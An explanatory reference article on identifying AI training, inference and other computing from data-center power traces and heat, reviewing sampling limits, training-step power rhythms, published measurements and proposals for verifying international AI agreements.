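# Identifying AI workloads from their power use and heat

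## What can a meter outside a computer reveal about its work?

Identifying AI workloads from power use and heat means inferring what kind of work a computer is doing from the electricity it draws and the heat it gives off, without reading its software or data. This is possible because a chip's power draw changes from moment to moment with the calculations it performs. A series of power readings is called a power trace, and a pattern in the trace that tends to accompany one kind of computing is called a signature. Most interest is in training large AI models, where thousands of chips work in step and their combined power draw rises and falls about once a second. Using this method to check on AI developers is a new idea, and most tests of it date from 2026 and used single chips, small servers and simulated facilities.

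A meter can show how much electricity a machine uses, when, and how regularly, but not the purpose of the work. Shavit pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that training a model for public benefit and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart expected that a finished model answering questions about sports would look very similar, from outside, to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity.

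### From the grid to the chip

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine draws electricity at a given instant. Energy, usually measured in kilowatt-hours, is the total it draws over a period. A chip that draws a steady 600 watts for an hour uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours, and so does a chip that switches between 900 and 300 watts every half second. The two look identical on an electricity bill, which records only energy, but different on a power trace, which records power over time.

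Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage. Transformers step the voltage down, and the current passes through switchgear and, in most buildings, battery systems that supply power during short outages. Distribution units feed the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies in the rack or server turn alternating current into direct current, and regulators on the circuit board lower the voltage to the roughly one volt that the chip uses. Cooling equipment, lights and ordinary computers draw on the same supply.

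A sensor can sit at almost any point along this route. On-chip telemetry is nearest the work. It consists of the chip's own readings of power, temperature and utilization, supplied through software, often about once a second. It costs almost nothing, but the operator controls the hardware and software that produce it. An external current sensor avoids part of that problem. It clamps around the cable that feeds a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work) and can take ten million readings a second. The facility meter is much further out, on the supply of a rack, a hall or the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume about ten readings a second there. They concentrate on the facility meter because they doubt that an international agreement would often give an outsider access to the chips.

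In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data center, whereas precise readings of single chips may require redesigned servers with an extra part between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. Whole-building readings are less precise about the chips. To find the chips' share of the power, an analyst has to estimate and subtract what the cooling, networking equipment and ordinary processors used, and every estimate adds error. Power supplies and batteries can also smooth out fast changes before they reach the meter.

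Another, simpler weakness is that a meter measures only the current that flows through it. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and to compare the meter's readings with the size of the cooling plant and the heat leaving the site.

### Sampling, averaging and the spectrum

How much a trace shows depends on how often the meter takes a reading. An electric oven, for example, might hold its temperature by switching its heating element on for thirty seconds and off for thirty. A meter that takes a reading every five seconds records the switching clearly. If the meter takes one reading a minute, every reading falls at the same point in the oven's one-minute cycle, so the oven appears to be always on or always off. If it takes one every 55 seconds, each reading falls five seconds earlier in the cycle than the last, and the record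 shows a false eleven-minute cycle, an effect engineers call aliasing.

A meter must generally sample a signal at least twice per cycle for the signal to show up properly. The highest frequency a trace can properly capture is therefore half its sampling rate, which engineers call the Nyquist limit. Careful engineers sample somewhat faster than twice per cycle, since readings at exactly that rate can all land on the midpoints of a smooth swing and miss it. They need considerably more readings to recover the shape of the swing as well as its rate.

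This is a practical constraint for AI training. Kimpson and colleagues describe a training run whose power use repeats 0.9 times a second (0.9 hertz) behind a meter that samples once a second. The readings show a false rhythm of 0.1 hertz, or one cycle every ten seconds, instead of the true one. On-chip telemetry at one reading a second has the same defect. Anyone who uses it to classify workloads has to rely on the level of power and its slower changes, or on the chip's other readings.

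Averaging can do as much damage as slow sampling. Many meters store the mean over an interval, and a meter that averages the oven over exactly one minute produces a flat line however often it reports. If a swing has frequency f and the averaging interval is τ, the fraction of the swing that survives is

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

For the 0.9-hertz run, an interval of a tenth of a second keeps about 99 percent of the swing, half a second keeps 70 percent, and a full second keeps 11 percent. Kimpson and colleagues find that a one-second interval weakens the training signal about a hundredfold relative to the meter's own noise, because signal strength is proportional to the square of the swing. Whoever installs the meter can avoid this loss by choosing a shorter interval.

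A frequency spectrum is a chart of how strongly a trace varies at each rate of repetition. The oven puts a sharp peak in the household's spectrum at one cycle a minute. Kettles and lamps switched on at irregular times spread their effect thinly over many frequencies, so the oven's peak can stand out even when the raw trace looks like a jumble. A longer trace can separate rhythms that are closer in frequency, and five minutes of readings can separate rhythms that differ by about 0.003 hertz. The extra length helps only if the rhythm stays steady, because a rhythm that drifts during the five minutes spreads its peak across neighboring frequencies.

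### Kinds of work and kinds of error

Five sorts of computing recur in the literature and in the practice of AI companies.

- Training adjusts the weights of a model, the numbers that determine its behavior, over a very large number of steps on a body of data. In synchronous training, the normal method for the largest models, many chips work on the same step and wait for one another before they start the next.
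- Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. A language model first reads the prompt, a stage that engineers call prefill, and then generates its answer piece by piece, which they call decode.
- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on less data and for a narrower purpose. It has the same step-by-step structure as training, on a smaller scale.
- Agent experimentation is work in which AI systems themselves write code, run it and act on the results, for instance to try out ideas for new models. It mixes inference with short training runs and with ordinary computing.
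- Non-AI computing covers everything else that a data center's chips can do. Climate models and cryptocurrency mining are examples that run on the same kinds of chip as AI.

To classify a trace, an analyst usually cuts it into windows of seconds to minutes and computes a score for each, such as the height of the tallest peak in its spectrum. Windows that score above a threshold are flagged as training. The detection rate is the share of training windows that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other windows that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little unless the false-alarm rate is reported with it.

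Kimpson and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate first. They simulate many traces of a data center that mainly runs inference, set the threshold at the score that only 1 percent of those traces exceed, and then count how many traces with a large training run score higher. Harmless work of a kind missing from the simulated traces may trigger false alarms far more than 1 percent of the time. The number of false alarms also depends on the period the rate covers. A rate of 1 percent per five-minute window produces about three false alarms a day on every meter, because a day contains 288 windows, while 1 percent per month-long run produces about one in every 100 runs.

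### Who reads the traces

Grid operators need power traces because they have to balance generation and demand from second to second, and a very large load that swings in a regular rhythm can upset that balance. Data-center owners use the traces for planning, since the peaks determine how many servers a hall's wiring and cooling can support. Kimpson and colleagues note that both groups already treat the power swings of AI training as an engineering problem. They are interested in the size and speed of the swings, and an owner can often find out what is running by asking.

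The operator of the computers may have reason to lie to a verifier, the outside party in an agreement on AI. Shavit models the operator as someone who wants to break the rules but will do so only while still appearing to comply, and compares the problem to nuclear safeguards. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities to tell the difference. An AI developer would also resist any inspection that exposed its models, code or data. A meter helps with both problems, because it takes no copy of the software and gives the verifier evidence that does not pass through the operator's chips. But the operator still controls everything behind the meter, including what the computers run.

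### What the verification proposals expected from power

Shavit's 2023 scheme relied on records from the chips themselves rather than on power measurements. At random moments, the low-level software on each AI chip would save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory and log a short digital fingerprint of them. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and check that the transcripts could have produced the logged weights. Governments would track chips from factory to owner so that none escaped the sampling. For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, Shavit estimated that about 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within thirty days of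 its end. This would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The scheme had a gap, however, that power measurement might help to fill. Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or running an unrelated job such as a climate model. Until someone found a reliable method, verifiers would have to exempt some chips from logging, and their assurance would cover only the chips the operator chose to submit.

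Scher and Thiergart listed power draw among the "high-level chip measures", together with the traffic between chips and the share of a chip's capacity in use. They doubted that such measures alone would work against a determined state. An operator could make training 20 percent slower so that it resembled inference, and they thought a government would accept the slowdown. They proposed a short period of access in which an inspector reads the code and records the power draw while the chips run an approved job, such as inference with a particular model on a particular cluster. After that, only the measurements continue. Readings close to the recorded baseline count as approved work, and if they clearly depart from it, the inspector checks the code again.

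They thought this could be done in under two years, though they did not know how steady the baselines would be. They had more hope for limits on the data that can flow between groups of chips. They also described one use of power measurements that requires no classification. A data center that draws no electricity cannot be training anything, provided the inspectors know about any generators on the site.

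Baker and colleagues gave power measurement its largest role, in a RAND working paper that had not been peer-reviewed. Power sensors are one of six layers of verification in their design, alongside features inside the chips, taps on the network, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The verifier uses the sensors to measure the total amount of computing, then checks that the declared work adds up to nearly all of it, a process called compute accounting. The verifier needs separate tests, such as re-running random pieces of a declared job on trusted chips, to establish that the declarations are true.

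They describe three ways to do the sum. The simplest counts chip-hours, the hours during which chips are active, which a meter on each server's supply can record. The verifier then works out how many chip-hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization here is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that a well-run job achieves. A chip with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and an assumed utilization of 40 percent performs 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations an hour, so a declared run of 1.44 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations accounts for a million chip-hours. If the meters have counted 1.3 million, 300,000 remain unexplained. This result depends on the assumed utilization. If the assumption is too low, a skilled operator gains spare capacity for secret work. An honest operator with mediocre engineers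 cannot account for all its hours if the assumption is too high.

Another way is to convert power into operations, by multiplying the power at each moment by the chip's efficiency and adding up over time:

total operations = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

where P is power and e is the number of operations per unit of energy. The trouble is e. It depends on the format of the numbers, the amount of data that moves in and out of memory, the clock speed, the temperature and even the wear on the chip, and a chip may run anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of its capacity. Baker and colleagues concede that a reading may yield only a "menu of options", so many operations if the chip was training and a different number if it was doing inference.

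The remaining method counts a chip-hour as explained only if its trace matches the signature that the declared job should produce. This requires a much more capable meter than counting active hours does. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator might evade the check by squeezing the declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its usual trace, then use the saved hours for something else.

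Baker and colleagues expected measurement from outside the chip to leave substantial error bars even at its best, so it suits cases where a small undeclared share of computing would do little harm. Narrow error bars might require one sensor for every AI chip, or millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but less exact. To match signatures, a verifier must first predict how a given job on a given cluster should look in a power trace, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

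## Why does training make power rise and fall in a rhythm?

Training runs in steps. Each step processes a small portion of the training data, called a batch, and takes almost the same amount of work as the one before. So if one stage of a step draws less power than the others, the power trace dips at every step.

### One training step

A step begins with the forward pass, in which each chip runs its share of the batch through the model, layer by layer, to produce predictions. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of two-byte numbers takes about 137 billion operations on about 100 megabytes of data, or roughly 1,400 operations per byte. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists specifications for Nvidia's H100 that imply it can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. Memory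 can therefore supply data faster than the arithmetic units can process it, so those units run almost constantly and the chip draws close to its rated maximum power.

The backward pass works back through the layers from the prediction errors to calculate gradients, which show how a change in each weight would affect the error. This is also matrix multiplication, but about twice as much, because a typical layer needs one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Wang and colleagues measured power ten times a second during fine-tuning on four GPUs and found a short interval of high power in the forward pass, then a longer one in which power varied more. Some systems save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) gives this recalculation its own power level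 and assumes in its model, without measuring it, that the forward pass draws more power than the backward pass.

At this point each chip has gradients only for its own share of the batch. The chips must average them, usually through an operation called all-reduce, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. The network limits how fast they can do this. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a GPU's power can fall from near its rated maximum to near idle while it communicates. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so all the chips pause together.

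The optimizer update then changes the weights. Common optimizers keep two running averages for every weight, so the chip reads several numbers from memory per weight, performs about a dozen simple operations and writes the results back. This is less than one operation per byte moved. Memory speed limits the update, so most of the arithmetic units are idle and the chip should draw less power than during the two passes. The update is hard to distinguish from the exchange on a power trace. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) attributes the dips in one training run to several causes, including the exchange of updates, the writing of new weights to memory and the loading of new data, and calls for separate meters on each component to measure how much each contributes.

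### How long a step takes

How often training steps repeat depends on the size of the model, the batch and the cluster. As a rough rule, training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model has 400 billion weights and each step covers 16 million tokens. One step then takes about 3.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. If 16,000 chips each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, the step lasts six seconds. Halving the batch, or doubling the number of chips at the same efficiency, would cut this to three seconds.

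Training often runs at about one step per second, but the rate varies. Choukse and colleagues describe power swings that repeat at intervals from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job.

Many runs also have a faster rhythm inside the step. If a chip's share of the batch does not fit in its memory, the chip processes it in several portions, running a forward and a backward pass on each, and adds up the gradients before the update. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in their fine-tuning traces. With eight portions, power in the six-second step above would also ripple about every three-quarters of a second. The ripple would probably be shallower than the main swing, because the chips don't have to wait for the whole cluster between portions.

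### Ko and Zhu's model of the rhythm

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, turned this cycle into a statistical model. They built it to study the stability of power grids, and Kimpson and colleagues later used it to generate the training traces on which they tested their detector. Each step has a high phase, when the chips compute, and a low phase, when they communicate. Step number i lasts

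T<sub>i</sub> = 1 / (f<sub>0</sub> (1 + ξ<sub>i</sub>))

where f<sub>0</sub> is the run's cadence and ξ<sub>i</sub> is a new random number for each step, usually between −0.1 and 0.1. Power in the two phases is

high phase: P = P<sub>0</sub> (1 + a<sub>i</sub> + η)

low phase: P = P<sub>0</sub> (1 − b<sub>i</sub> + η)

Here P<sub>0</sub> is the normal power of the high phase, and b<sub>i</sub> is the drop, which averages 30 percent in training. The term a<sub>i</sub> raises or lowers a whole high phase by around 5 percent, and η adds faster fluctuations of a few percent. Ko and Zhu use the same structure for fine-tuning, with different values.

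| Quantity in Ko and Zhu's model | Large training run | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence, steps per second | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Typical random variation in the cadence from step to step | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the step in the high phase | 55% to 80% | 70% to 90% |
| Average drop in the low phase | 30% | 80% |

A training run whose power rises and falls at 0.9 hertz has steps of about 1.1 seconds, most of them between 1.0 and 1.2. If the high-power phase takes up 70 percent of the step, a 700-watt chip draws full power for about 0.8 seconds and then about 490 watts for 0.3 seconds.

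Ko and Zhu had no public measurements from the newest AI data centers, so they assembled these values from other studies. The cadence range comes from grid monitoring that linked AI data centers to oscillations near one hertz, and the length of the high phase comes from studies of GPU activity. The figure for random variation has weaker support because it comes from data on how much GPU use varies, not how much the length of a training step varies.

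The 30 percent drop is also hard to reconcile with the near-idle power that Choukse and colleagues report. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts an H100's idle power at about 100 watts, so a fall from 700 watts to idle would be an 86 percent drop. The size of the drop probably depends largely on how much computing continues during the exchange. The two figures imply a swing of about 200 to 600 watts per chip, a wide range for anyone trying to predict a run's signature.

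The length of the high phase matters too. Suppose that power switches sharply between two levels that differ by ΔP and stays at the upper one for a share d of each step. In the spectrum, the part of this swing that falls exactly at the cadence is a sine wave with an amplitude of

(2ΔP / π) · sin(πd)

and the remainder appears at multiples of the cadence. The amplitude is 63 percent of ΔP when the high phase fills 55 percent of the step, but only 37 percent when it fills 80 percent. Two runs with equally deep dips can therefore produce spectral peaks of quite different heights.

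### Why the cadence drifts

The random variation in Ko and Zhu's model does not change a run's average cadence, because fast and slow steps balance out. But the timing errors accumulate, and after a few minutes the steps no longer line up with a regular clock. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that this widens the spectral peak to about 0.06 hertz for a run near one step per second. That width is roughly twenty times the smallest frequency difference a five-minute trace can show.

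Real runs also speed up and slow down for longer periods. If one chip in 10,000 takes 10 percent longer to compute, all the others wait for it. Kimpson and colleagues draw on studies of production clusters in which such slowdowns lasted for a whole job. Overheating GPUs, congested network links and overloaded ordinary processors can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day shift the speed by another 1 to 2 percent. That daily change alone would move a 0.9-hertz cadence by 0.01 to 0.02 hertz, enough to show up in a five-minute spectrum.

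To represent these changes, Kimpson and colleagues multiply the cadence by a factor g that wanders around 1:

g<sub>i</sub> − 1 = (1 − θ)(g<sub>i−1</sub> − 1) + ε<sub>i</sub>

They set θ to 0.02, so each step keeps 98 percent of the previous step's deviation and adds a small random change ε. A slowdown in this model mostly fades over fifty to a hundred steps, or one to two minutes at one step per second. Many of the slowdowns in the production studies last much longer. They test a range of values for the size of the deviations.

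### Why swings add up across thousands of chips

If 10,000 chips each swing by 300 watts and all rise and fall together, the total swing is 3 megawatts. If they fluctuate independently, most of the rises cancel against falls in other chips. The variances of independent fluctuations add, so the total swing grows only as the square root of the number of chips. The square root of 10,000 is 100, which makes the total swing about 30 kilowatts. For chips that draw 600 watts on average, the synchronized swing is half of the cluster's average power, and the independent swing is half a percent.

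Many clusters lie between these extremes. Ten separate jobs of 1,000 chips each would swing by 300 kilowatts apiece. If the jobs are independent, their combined swing is about √10 × 300 kilowatts, or 0.95 megawatts. But they may not always be independent. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) considers whether jobs that share a limit on total power could synchronize, since each job slows down when their combined demand reaches the limit.

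Synchronization also deepens each chip's own power swing by forcing the chip to wait for others. Kimpson and colleagues measured training on a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, which had no other chips to exchange gradients with. The rhythm was visible, but power changed by only about 0.4 percent of a draw of around 370 watts. Even if 10,000 chips swung by that amount in unison, the total swing would be only 15 kilowatts. Single-chip tests can therefore show what the passes and the update look like, but they greatly understate the size of the power swings in a large run.

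### Measurements from larger runs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on training its Llama 3.1 models, gave an early public account of the effect. It reported that power use across the data center could change by tens of megawatts when many GPUs paused or resumed work at the same time. That figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. The largest model ran on up to 16,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts, or about 11 megawatts for the chips alone. The servers' other parts and additional chips in the same building would add to that.

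*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger estimate, in which power falls from 35 to 7 megawatts whenever the GPUs in a 50,000-GPU job communicate. It names Llama 3 as an example of such a job, but Meta reports less than a third as many GPUs. The estimate also assumes that every chip's power drops by 80 percent at once.

Choukse and colleagues published a power trace recorded from racks of H100 servers in a large production job. Most of its variation is between 0.2 and 3 hertz, which includes the whole cadence range in Ko and Zhu's model. Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment with a trace based on the same recording, in which the deepest dips come about 22 seconds apart. Whatever causes those dips, a single production run can evidently have a slow rhythm as well as a fast one.

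Smaller multi-server runs show the same basic pattern. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* includes a power trace from training a 70-billion-weight Llama model on eight servers at Sustainable Metal Cloud, a computing company. Power follows a square wave, dropping at regular intervals on all eight servers at once. Power also dips at times on individual servers, probably while they wait for results from others.

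*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports tests in which a similar model was fine-tuned on different numbers of servers. Average power rose in proportion to the number of servers, and the fluctuations were consistent with a cycle of computing and communication. Each cycle included time spent moving data between the GPUs and CPUs, because this setup kept some of the optimizer's data outside GPU memory. Setup choices like this can lengthen the low-power phase without any change to the model.

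More such data are becoming available. *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) provides power traces from a supercomputer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, with five or ten readings a second, which is fast enough to follow a one-second rhythm. The dataset also includes power profiles for whole facilities, but these are simulated rather than measured.

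### Starts, stops and checkpoints

The largest changes in power often come from events outside the normal training step, such as a job starting or stopping. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server with eight H100s drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model. The team sampled power once a minute, which is too slow to record the rhythm but enough to show how much power changes when a job starts or stops. If 1,250 such servers, with 10,000 GPUs in all, started or stopped a job at the same time, power would change by about 7.6 megawatts, two and a half times the synchronized swing in the scaling example.

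A training run takes some time to start, and its power use follows a recognizable pattern during that time. In the traces of Wang and colleagues, power rises to one steady level as the program loads and to another as the software prepares the chips, before the training steps begin. Inference runs in the same dataset have similar levels at the start, so these levels alone do not identify training.

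The operator also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which the run can resume after a failure. Wang and colleagues found that computing largely stopped during each save and power fell to a low plateau. When the software saves after a fixed number of steps, these plateaus recur regularly. In Meta's runs, each GPU saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per checkpoint, and Meta tried to shorten the pauses and save more often so that it would lose less work in a failure. Crashes and restarts produce similar drops at irregular times. Jensen and colleagues expect a large cluster to have a planned or unplanned interruption of this kind every few minutes.

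### Engineering that weakens the rhythm

Developers have a strong reason to shorten the low-power phase even if no one is monitoring their power use, because expensive chips do little useful work while they wait. One common method is to overlap communication with computation. The backward pass starts at the model's last layer, so the chips can begin exchanging that layer's gradients over the network while they are still working on earlier layers.

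Suppose a step has 0.8 seconds of computing and 0.4 seconds of communication. Without overlap, it lasts 1.2 seconds, and the high-power phase fills two-thirds of it. If three-quarters of the communication overlaps with the backward pass, the low-power phase shrinks to 0.1 seconds and the step to 0.9 seconds, so the run is a third faster. The part of the power swing at the step frequency also falls by about 60 percent, according to the square-wave formula, even if the dips stay just as deep. Scheduling other useful work in the chips' idle gaps can have a similar effect. But Choukse and colleagues find that most training of this type still has a significant wait at the end of each step.

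A more radical change is to synchronize less often. In asynchronous training, chips update the weights without waiting for all the others, which removes the shared pause. Choukse and colleagues note that this can make the model less accurate or slow its progress, but they urge developers to explore it to reduce strain on the grid.

Another option is to let groups of chips train separate copies of the model and combine the copies only after many steps. The groups can't be very small if the model is large. A model with 400 billion two-byte weights needs 800 gigabytes, which fills the memory of ten H100s before counting gradients and optimizer data. The chips within a group still have to exchange data and wait for one another during every step, so ten independent groups of 1,000 chips would behave like the ten separate jobs in the scaling example, with a combined swing of 0.95 megawatts instead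 of 3.

The groups can also be in different places. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might share one large training run. If the chips within each site still synchronized at every step and swung by 300 watts each, a meter at each site would record a swing of 1.5 megawatts.

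## What do inference, AI agents, idle chips and other computing look like?

Inference also runs in steps, but they are much shorter than training steps. Servers that answer different users don't need to wait for one another, so their power use rises and falls with demand. The power use of other kinds of computing ranges from almost constant to a regular cycle that closely resembles that of training.

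### Prefill and decode

In prefill, a language model processes all the tokens of a prompt together. The chip uses each weight it reads from memory for one multiplication and one addition per token. If a weight takes up two bytes, that is one operation per byte per token, or 1,000 operations per byte for a 1,000-token prompt. An H100 needs only about 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so its power draw is high, as in the forward pass of training.

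In decode, the model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip must read the weights again for every token. With a single request, it performs only about one operation per byte read, so most of its arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives from memory. Handling several requests together reduces this idle time because the chip can use each reading of the weights for all of them, but an H100 would need about 300 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic units busy.

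*From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) draws on earlier measurements to estimate that a GPU uses 80 to 90 percent of its rated power during prefill and 40 to 60 percent during decode. The gap can be smaller on other chips. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, each with a power limit of 600 watts, as it solved mathematics problems one at a time. Although this work is mostly decode, each GPU drew about 420 watts, or 70 percent of its limit. Lowering the limit to 400 watts did not slow the GPUs, which is consistent with memory limiting their speed. At 300 watts, their speed fell to about a third.

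### Serving many requests at once

Most inference servers now use continuous batching. When the model finishes one answer, the software immediately gives its place in the batch to a waiting request, so the batch can change from one decode step to the next. The prefill of a new request often runs alongside the decode of older ones.

Wilkins and colleagues measured GPU power four times a second on servers with eight A100s or H100s. When a small Llama model received one request every four seconds on average, power jumped as each request arrived, stayed on a plateau during decode and dropped when the answer was complete. With more traffic the plateaus overlapped, and under heavy load power stayed near a ceiling except for dips when the queue was empty.

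They used such recordings to build a generator of artificial traces. It sorts the measured power readings into 8 to 12 operating states, from idle to full load, each with its own average and spread. A neural network then learns to predict the state from the number of active requests and the latest change in that number. Given a new schedule of requests, the generator predicts the state z<sub>t</sub> at each moment and draws a power reading from that state's normal distribution:

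P<sub>t</sub> ~ N(μ<sub>z<sub>t</sub></sub>, σ²<sub>z<sub>t</sub></sub>)

For models that use all their weights for every token, the total energy of the artificial traces was on average within 5 percent of the measured value, and the fluctuations had almost the same timing. For two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the energy error was about 11 percent and the timing of the fluctuations matched poorly, because the choice of weights changes the power in ways that the number of requests doesn't predict.

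Decode has a regular but very fast step. Luo and colleagues' server generated about 48 tokens a second for a single request, which implies about 48 steps a second, far more than in a large training run. A meter too slow to capture these steps mainly records changes in the batch. Requests arrive at irregular times and their answers vary in length, so power changes at many different rates, with none dominating. The spectrum therefore has a broad hump instead of a sharp peak.

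Kimpson and colleagues simulate inference as a steady load at half of peak power, plus random fluctuations spread between 0.1 and 4 hertz. They add a slow variation for mixture-of-experts models and brief prefill pulses at random times, about one every 12 seconds. Between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, where they search for training, this simulated inference fluctuates more than training does, but its spectrum has about ten times less contrast between peaks and background. Inference lacks a sharp peak because of how serving software works. The size of the fluctuations is less certain, because Kimpson and colleagues chose it to make detection difficult and did not check it against measured traces.

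### The daily cycle

Fast fluctuations partly cancel across many servers, and a slower pattern becomes visible. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a day at a site with 240 servers, using a record of requests to a Microsoft coding service. The standard deviation of power was 58 percent of the average for one server but only 13 percent for the whole site. If the servers had varied independently, the site's figure would have been about 4 percent, which is 58 divided by the square root of 240. The daily rise and fall in demand, which affects every server, probably explains most of the difference. The site's power averaged 0.63 megawatts, peaked at 0.75 in the afternoon, and never changed by more than 0.11 in fifteen minutes.

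*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* reports a similar pattern in a simulated one-megawatt inference facility, also based on Microsoft's request records. Power rises after 9 a.m., falls after 10 p.m. and is lower at weekends. But a simulated facility that ran only training and fine-tuning jobs also had a daily cycle, because people submit more jobs during the day. When either facility was busy 80 percent of the time on average, the cycle largely disappeared, since most servers were in use around the clock. A daily cycle is therefore better evidence of human demand than of inference, and a flat load may only mean that the facility is full.

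### Measurements on H100 servers

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* bases its simulated facilities on measurements from the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The team recorded on-chip telemetry every tenth of a second from servers whose four H100 GPUs and two CPUs have a combined rating of 3.52 kilowatts.

For inference, one server ran a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. Under a steady stream of requests, its power leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 requests a second, with occasional sudden drops. The server also ran offline inference, receiving all the prompts at once. Power rose almost immediately, and with about 325 prompts or more it again reached about 2.8 kilowatts. It then held steady or declined until the job ended, 10 to 85 seconds after it began. Power probably declined because the batch shrank, since no new requests replaced the finished ones.

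The fine-tuning jobs spent about three minutes loading and preparing. Their power use then swung rapidly, with short periods of low activity between swings. Training an image generator caused the largest swings. Its power use on 16 servers moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, especially when the software paused training to test the model by generating images, so much of the variation in this run came from inference.

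With every server occupied, the simulated inference facility drew an average of 80 percent of its rated power, and the training facility drew 73 percent. The fine-tuning jobs may have drawn unusually little because each GPU processed one example at a time and exchanged data with the ordinary processors. But *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites measurements from Microsoft's data centers in which inference drew less power than training. Average power seems to depend a good deal on how efficiently each job uses its chips.

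The published dataset from Vercellino and colleagues includes each job's settings, so other researchers can use the traces to train or test a classifier.

### Fine-tuning on a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) examined fine-tuning much more closely in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They used an external probe on a single H200 to record five-second traces of 17 models with 4 to 21 billion weights, during inference and three forms of fine-tuning.

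Nearly all of the variation in current was below 20 kilohertz, and the parts of a training step differed most clearly below 200 hertz. The forward pass had a spectrum much like that of inference, as expected, since both perform the same calculation. The optimizer update stood out as a quiet interval. This interval is shorter in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

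Full fine-tuning starts from a finished model's weights instead of random numbers, but it performs the same calculations as training from scratch. An observer can therefore tell the two apart in a power trace only by indirect signs, such as the number of chips, the length of the run or the cadence. Cadence is a weak sign because their ranges overlap in Ko and Zhu's model.

### Idle chips, science, mining and rendering

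Idle chips are the easiest to recognize. The H100s at the National Laboratory of the Rockies drew 72.5 watts when idle, about a tenth of their rating, with a standard deviation of 0.1 watts. An ordinary power meter records this as a low, flat line. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used responds only to changes faster than 34 hertz, so it cannot measure this steady level. In its signal, an idle chip appears as faint high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kilohertz.

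Non-AI work has no common signature. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 185 non-AI runs with on-chip telemetry, including 65 of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing and 34 of idle chips. Judging by how these tasks work, mining should draw high, steady power because it repeats one short calculation without pause. Rendering software loads a scene and then calculates one image after another, so its power should dip between images, at intervals that depend on how complicated each image is. Video processing should be steadier if the frames arrive at a constant rate.

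Scientific computing is the most varied. Rahman and Tajdari's scientific runs included Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies, and simulations of many bodies that attract one another. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including sorting, copying memory, matrix multiplication and an idle chip. Most of these are building blocks of programs, run in a loop. A real climate model combines many such operations, exchanges data between chips and writes results to disk, so its trace may look quite different from any of these.

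### Loads that resemble training

The jobs that look most like training repeatedly run a large calculation and then pause. Kimpson and colleagues say that some ordinary inference may follow this cycle, such as dedicated prefill servers and bulk offline inference.

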